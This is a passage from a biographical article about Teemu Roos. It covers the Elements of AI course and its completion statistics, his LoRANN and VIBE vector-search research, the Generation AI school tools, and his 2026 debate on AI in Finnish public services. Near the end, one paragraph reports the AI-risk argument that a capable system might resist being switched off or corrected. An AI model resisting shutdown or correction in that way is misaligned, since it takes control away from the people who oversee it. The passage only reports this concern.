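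Roos had long known the odds form of Bayes' rule. *Three Concepts* (Tirri and Myllymäki, 2006), the slides for a course by his two doctoral supervisors, also uses it, and Roos lectured on another part of that course series in 2007. The next section of Elements of AI introduces naive Bayes, and the following chapter includes logistic regression. Roos had studied the relationship between these two methods in his thesis, but most introductory courses cover both, so his research may have influenced the explanations more than the choice of topics.

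Roos wrote the original text more than four years before ChatGPT. An update on large language models followed in September 2023.

### One percent of Finns

At the launch, the university and Reaktor set out to teach 1 percent of Finns, about 54,000 people, the basics of AI. They also challenged employers to train their staff, and more than 200 organisations had pledged to do so by September. By then nearly 90,000 people from over 80 countries had enrolled, according to the University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI*. The course was already the most popular in the university's history.

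On 6 September 2018, at a graduation ceremony for the first students, Roos announced that the 1 percent goal had been reached months ahead of schedule. He used a generous count in the speech, *Knowledge is power*, including tens of thousands of people who had used Elements of AI and thousands more whose employers had trained them from other sources. But only 7,500 people worldwide had completed the course by the beginning of that month. Most of the 54,000 people counted must therefore have signed up or started without finishing.

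A later claim has a similar problem. FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries* quotes the university's rector, Sari Lindblom, as saying in May 2021 that about 2 percent of Finns had completed the course. That would be roughly 110,000 people, but Heintz and Roos put completions in all countries at just over 80,000 that month, so the rector was probably thinking of sign-ups.

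In May 2019, Sweden became the second country to adopt the course nationally. In December, at the end of its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Finland offered the course to all member states in their own languages. The employment minister, Timo Harakka, said the course replaced the "usual pens and notebooks and trinkets" that presidencies hand out.

The course also changed Roos's working life. In 2017 almost all his listed trips were to research meetings, on subjects such as evolutionary networks and manuscripts. In 2019 he gave a keynote at UNESCO in Paris and another in Norway on "AI Education for All: the Finnish Way", and spent much of the autumn at technology and policy events. He also went to a stemmatology workshop in Cambridge that April.

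In his graduation speech, Roos had promised a sequel with programming exercises for spring 2019. It came out in October 2020 as *Building AI*, which teaches the algorithms themselves and makes coding optional. Announcing it, Roos argued that people should help shape the change brought by AI "instead of people just adapting to the doings of a technological elite" (ChannelX, 2020). By then, more than half a million people had signed up for the first course.

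The total passed one million in May 2023, when the course was available in 26 languages, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics*. It had passed two million by July 2026, according to Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI*. The national versions depend on local partners, and not all of them have lasted. Aschemann notes that nobody is actively maintaining the Austrian version and the provider is looking for a new partner there.

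In 2019 the course won the Communications Act of the Year prize from Finnish communication professionals, and the Nokia Foundation gave a recognition award to Roos and Hanna Hagström, Reaktor's director of AI. The trade magazine *Tivi* named Roos IT Influencer of the Year. The course also won a grand prize in MIT's Inclusive Innovation Challenge and, in 2022, a German Design Award for its communication design.

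### Sign-ups, completions and learning

Most publicity for the course uses the number of sign-ups. For three dates there are also figures for completions:

| Date | Signed up | Completed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | about 90,000 | 7,500 | 8% | University of Helsinki |
| May 2021 | over 680,000 | over 80,000 | 12% | Heintz and Roos |
| March 2024 | 1,278,151 | 158,543 | 12% | Roos |

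The first share is low partly because many of those students had just begun. FCAI reported a completion rate of 15.9 percent in May 2021, higher than the 11.9 percent that Heintz and Roos give for the whole world, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Both figures are high for a free online course, since Heintz and Roos cite an average of 3.1 percent for courses on edX, a large American platform, in 2017 and 2018.

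Sweden had a better completion rate but much worse reach. Of 33,184 people who registered for the Swedish version, 19.4 percent finished. The project aimed for 150,000 registrations. *Elements of AI*, a project summary published by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that helped fund the project, reports about 41,000 in May 2021, little more than a quarter of the target. Project members wrote the summary, and its dates are unreliable because the page was last updated in April 2021, a month before the date of that count. Even so, the project clearly missed its target by a wide margin.

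Swedish students could also earn university credits through Linköping University, where Fredrik Heintz was responsible for the course. They had to upload their certificate and then pass a six-question test, with one question from each chapter, by answering at least four correctly. From autumn 2019 to the end of 2020, 5,420 students, the oldest aged 83, registered for credits, and 2,606 (48 percent) obtained them. This rate is not comparable with the completion rates above, because some students had already finished the online course when they registered.

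Students gave the Linköping course an average of 4.4 out of 5 in 2020. Their most common complaints were about administration. They needed at least three accounts on at least four platforms, and some reported that getting their result validated took longer than the course itself.

These numbers show that people liked the course, and that a large minority of those seeking credits could answer questions about it afterwards. But Heintz and Roos did not test students beforehand or compare them with people who had not taken the course, so it is unclear how much anyone learned. They also did not measure the ability to judge claims about AI, which Roos had named in 2018 as the purpose. Both were responsible for the course they were evaluating.

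To Roos's surprise, people with academic training in computer science told him that the course had made them think for the first time about ethical questions, such as the link between recommendation systems and political polarisation. He told Nevala that this had convinced him the university should cover such issues much better in its own computer science degrees.

### The company's interest

Reaktor did its share of the work for free and, according to Hagström, never counted the hours. She said the main goal was to cooperate with the university, but acknowledged that the attention "may benefit us in the future". In her view, the project would have failed if either side had been opportunistic. The project also received public money, including from two Finnish ministries and the European Commission.

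The commercial benefit has since become more direct. Valtonen is now chief executive of MinnaLearn, a learning company that grew out of Reaktor's work on the course and replaced Reaktor as the university's partner. The Elements of AI website advertises MinnaLearn's paid training for companies alongside the free courses, so a project under the university's name also brings MinnaLearn customers.

Some of the paid training also differs from what Roos described in 2018. MinnaLearn's *Elements of AI for Business* has four of the six chapters that are still in the free course. It leaves out problem solving and probability, including the exercises on Bayes' rule. Another product offers staff "AI literacy" in 60 minutes and promises confident everyday use of AI, whereas Roos had put understanding before practical skills.

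## Research, schools and public views since 2020

Roos has been a full professor since January 2020 and leads the CoSCo research group with Petri Myllymäki. On his home page, he lists four doctoral researchers and a postdoc in his own team, and one regular course, Introduction to Data Science.

His position at FCAI is less clear. HIIT's *Sustainability to receive increased attention at FCAI* reports that he left the centre's steering group but continued to lead the education programme, which was doing so well that other areas needed the support more. *Teemu Roos*, a biography on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also names him as the programme's leader. By March 2026, however, his home page described him only as "affiliated" with FCAI. He may have given up the post, but the page is weak evidence because parts of it are years out of date.

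FCAI's eight-year programme runs until the end of 2026, according to VTT. Aalto University coordinates a new research flagship, FCAI-X, which will develop new AI methods (Aalto University's *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa* (2026)). It is unclear whether Roos has a role in it.

### Searching by similarity

Since at least 2016, Roos has worked on fast similarity search with Ville Hyvönen, who took his doctorate in 2023, and Elias Jääsaari, now a doctoral researcher in the group. Search engines and recommendation systems often use a neural network to turn each text or picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar items get similar numbers. They then find relevant items by searching for the stored lists closest to the query's list. Many chatbots also use this kind of search to look up passages related to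 a question before a language model answers it.

The usual measure of closeness is the inner product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. One collection in the group's tests holds 1.34 million texts with 768 numbers each, so comparing a query with all of them takes about a billion multiplications. Approximate nearest neighbour search avoids most of this work but sometimes misses an item. Researchers measure its accuracy by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours it finds. If it finds 95 of the 100 nearest items, its recall is 95 percent.

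*LoRANN* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos, 2024) builds on a common search method. The program sorts the stored items into clusters in advance. When a query arrives, it picks the clusters whose centres are closest, gives every item in them a rough score, and computes exact inner products only for the best candidates. *LoRANN* introduces a new way to calculate the rough scores with less computation.

Take a cluster of 1,000 items with 768 numbers each. Exact scores for a query x would take 768,000 multiplications. LoRANN replaces the cluster's table of numbers, Cᵀ, with the product of two much thinner tables:

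exact scores = x·Cᵀ ≈ (x·A)·B

A has 768 rows and 32 columns, and B has 32 rows and 1,000 columns. The program multiplies x by A, which gives 32 numbers, and then multiplies these by B to get 1,000 approximate scores. This takes 32 × (768 + 1,000) = 56,576 multiplications, about a fourteenth of the original number.

The shortcut works because the scores within a cluster tend to rise and fall together. For example, if one query gives three items the scores 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 3, 6 and 9, both sets of scores are multiples of the pattern 1, 2, 3. The program then only has to calculate one number per query and multiply the pattern by it. Real scores are less regular, but Jääsaari and colleagues found that 32 patterns were enough for a wide range of collections.

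The program finds the patterns for each cluster before it answers any real queries:

1. Take the training queries that would land in or near the cluster and compute their exact scores for every item in it. This gives a table with one row per query and one column per item.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a table into patterns, to find the 32 patterns that account for most of the scores. Call the table of these patterns V.
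3. Set A = CᵀV and B = Vᵀ.

Statisticians have known this procedure since the 1970s as reduced-rank regression. No other pair of tables of the same size gives a smaller total squared error on the training queries. Because LoRANN fits its tables to training queries, it can adapt to the queries people actually send if a sample is available. Otherwise it uses the stored items as training queries. The main alternative, product quantization, cuts each stored list into short pieces and replaces every piece with an entry from a small codebook.

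Rounding the numbers in A and B to 8-bit integers saves time and memory. For a million items in 1,000 clusters, the tables take about 57 megabytes, while the original lists take about 3 gigabytes. The saving applies only to the scoring step, because the program still needs the original lists for the final exact check.

With the clusters held fixed, the new scoring was faster than product quantization at the same recall on seven of eight collections. It also did better with about 16 bytes per item than product quantization did with about 64. The complete LoRANN program beat the product-quantization programs on 15 of 16 collections.

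The comparison with graph methods was closer. These methods link each stored item to similar ones and follow the links towards the query. On most collections, LoRANN was faster than Glass, a leading graph program, at lower recall and slower at higher recall, with the crossover somewhere between 80 and 99 percent. High recall requires searching many clusters, which removes much of LoRANN's advantage. The method also works poorly for lists of fewer than about 100 numbers, because using 32 patterns then simplifies little.

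### Testing the search programs

The standard benchmark for such programs still consists largely of older kinds of data, such as raw pixels. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, including Roos, 2025) offers a replacement built from modern embeddings. The 2026 revision compares 22 programs on 19 collections of between 188,000 and 21 million items. Each program runs on a single processor core and answers 1,000 test queries per collection, and the benchmark records the program's speed at each level of recall.

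On each of the 11 collections whose queries resemble the stored items, the fastest program at 95 percent recall was a graph program (Glass, SymphonyQG or NGT-QG). LoRANN was among the fastest on some image collections but was less dependable on difficult queries. With settings that gave at least 90 percent recall on average, it found nearly all the neighbours for the 100 easiest queries but only 73 and 77 percent for the 100 hardest in two collections, compared with 81 and 83 percent for Glass.

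In the other eight collections, queries and stored items differ in kind, as when someone types text to search for pictures. All the programs Jääsaari and colleagues compared on one text-to-image collection were slower with such queries. Methods designed for such queries did not beat the best general ones on text or picture search. Many programs also had trouble reaching high recall on data prepared with *LEMUR* (2026), a newer method by Jääsaari and others for texts with several embeddings each.

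The ranking changed most on data from inside language models. A model processing a long text has to find the earlier words that matter most for the current one, which is also a search for large inner products. On two such datasets, Glass and another popular graph program never reached 50 percent recall. LoRANN did very well, as did MLANN, an earlier method from the same Helsinki researchers, and RoarGraph, a graph method built for unusual queries. Jääsaari and colleagues acknowledge that recall may be the wrong measure here, because what matters is the error in the model's output.

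The researchers were testing several of their own programs, which is a reason for caution. But competing programs ranked first in their main comparison, and anyone can rerun it with the public code. They used only one type of processor, so the ranking could differ on other hardware.

### Oceans, space weather and health

Much of the group's other recent work is forecasting and measurement for other sciences. Daniel Holmberg, one of Roos's doctoral researchers, uses graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points. With Roos and others, he has applied them to regional ocean forecasting (2024) and to the movements of infants (2025). Roos also manages FAISER, a project on fast prediction of conditions in space. The University of Helsinki lists the project as running from September 2024 to August 2028.

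A 2025 paper Roos wrote with health researchers is closer to his doctoral work. It is about forecasting subjective cognitive decline, in which people notice their own memory or thinking getting worse. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a version of the diagrams in his thesis that follows variables over time.

### From preschool workshops to Generation AI

Elements of AI was for adults, but Roos soon turned to schools as well. In March 2020 he took part in an online meeting of a British parliamentary group about bringing AI into teaching. The next year the Jenny and Antti Wihuri Foundation gave 80,000 euros to his project AI and Children, described in FCAI's *Children in preschool and primary school to explore artificial intelligence*. Computer scientists and educational scientists at the University of Helsinki worked on the project with the University of Eastern Finland. The children's author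 Linda Liukas and Mehackit, a business partner, contributed ideas.

For the first year, the team planned a tour of workshops in preschools and primary schools. Preschoolers can't work through an online course alone, so the team planned the sessions with teachers and included crafts that needed no computer. Roos argued that AI was easier than programming to explore in the physical world, because children could start without knowing the basics of information technology. He gave the example of a group of students who did cheerleading as a hobby and had designed a bot that used computer vision to recognise different moves.

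The larger project that followed, Generation AI (2022–2028), has a more political purpose. Its goals include teaching pupils how others can use AI to discriminate, polarise and break trust, according to the Research Council of Finland's *Generation AI*. It also aims to produce evidence for future curriculum reforms. Matti Tedre of the University of Eastern Finland leads the project, which also involves researchers from Helsinki and Oulu and the company Code School Finland. Roos heads its technology development, according to HIIT's *Open Education of the Year Award for Generation AI Project* (2025).

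One of its main tools, the Generation AI Teachable Machine, lets pupils build a classifier without programming. They collect and label examples, train the program, and turn the result into a small application. A class might photograph apples and pears, then test the program on new fruit. If all the apples were on a red table, the program may have learned to recognise the table. Such accidental patterns are also a problem in Roos's own field. Pupils can find the mistake by testing the program with a pear on the same table, then correct it by adding better pictures and training the program again.

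The Social Media Machine imitates a social media service and shows processes that users of a real one can't see. If a pupil keeps responding to pictures of dogs, the program records this, adds an interest in dogs to their profile, groups them with pupils who have similar profiles, and recommends more of what the group responds to. The class can see how a few actions turn into a profile and how the profile changes what each person sees next. There is also a game in which pupils try to fool a classifier, and a tool for building a small language model.

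All of this runs in the pupil's browser. The tools don't track users or send their data outside the classroom, according to University of Eastern Finland's *Europe’s best AI literacy initiative for education comes from Finland* (2026). That makes them better suited to teaching children about profiling than tools that profile children for someone else's benefit.

The whole project, rather than Roos personally, has won several prizes. In May 2025 it received Finland's national award for open educational materials. On 30 June 2026 it won the European Union's Digital Skills Award for education, in a category with 90 entries. On 9 September it received a UNESCO prize for the use of technology in education. The University of Eastern Finland's *Finnish research project promoting AI literacy wins the UNESCO ICT in Education* (2026) reports that the jury praised the project's "numerous peer-reviewed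 studies".

By then people in more than 50 countries had used the tools over 200,000 times, which is good evidence that teachers find them practical. But the count can include the same class many times and, like the number of sign-ups for Elements of AI, does not measure how much anyone learned.

### Hype, doom and alternatives

Roos has long treated AI as a present-day matter rather than science fiction. His 2018 editorial on AI literacy objected to talk of both killer robots and miracle applications. Around the same time, Roos, then an associate professor, argued that society needed long-term research and broad access to education to benefit from AI with as little damage as possible (HIIT's *Teemu Roos emphasises the role of universities in realising the benefits*). His slogan "make AI boring again" also became the title of a contribution, listed by Bruegel, on how AI education can improve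 people's experience at work.

In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, Roos said in FCAI's *Artificial intelligence facilitates and increases efficiency, but does not replace humans* that the aim of automating intelligence was to make human work easier and more effective. He said it did not mean replacing the human intellect.

By 2026 Roos was warning more about who controls AI. In June, Juha Majanen, the top civil servant at Finland's finance ministry, proposed rebuilding public services around AI by 2031. The ministry expected productivity to rise by at least 20 percent. Roos told the news agency STT that he wondered what this figure was based on, since studies of AI adoption typically found gains of only a few percent (Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026)). Those studies measured older systems than Finland would be using in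 2031, so they can't rule out a much larger gain. But the ministry's head of information technology later admitted that the 20 percent was a best-case scenario with no calculation behind it.

Majanen also wanted a Finnish cloud service to run whichever model was best at the time. Roos replied that this was not technically possible at present, because the leading American companies treat their models as trade secrets and would not put them where Finns could inspect them. This obstacle is commercial, and it does not apply to open models. Roos suggested that some public services could use small or medium-sized open models, which an agency can run securely on its own computers. Majanen answered that the models in the cloud could well be European, Nordic or Finnish. The two men were therefore closer on this point than the dispute suggests.

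Roos objected most to Majanen's claim that Finland had no alternative to adopting AI as widely and quickly as possible. He said he was used to hearing this from politicians but found it odd coming from an official, and that there were always alternatives to discuss. The next day, when Generation AI won its EU award, he said young people needed support for their own thinking and the chance to shape technology at a time when "our sense of control is disappearing".

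He means control in the sense of people's influence over how companies and governments use AI. Other researchers worry that humans could lose control of AI systems themselves, and some now consider this a near-term danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The argument is roughly that companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own, and that a capable system has a reason to resist being switched off or corrected if that would stop it from reaching its goal. Developers can't yet reliably check which goals a system has learned, and AI that speeds up AI research could leave them little time to find out.

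Roos's complaint about killer robots doesn't answer this argument, which doesn't depend on robots or malice. He doesn't address it in his June 2026 remarks either, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind about such risks since 2018. His home page lists Kaj Sotala, who takes the risks of advanced AI seriously and writes about them, among his former master's students (2015).
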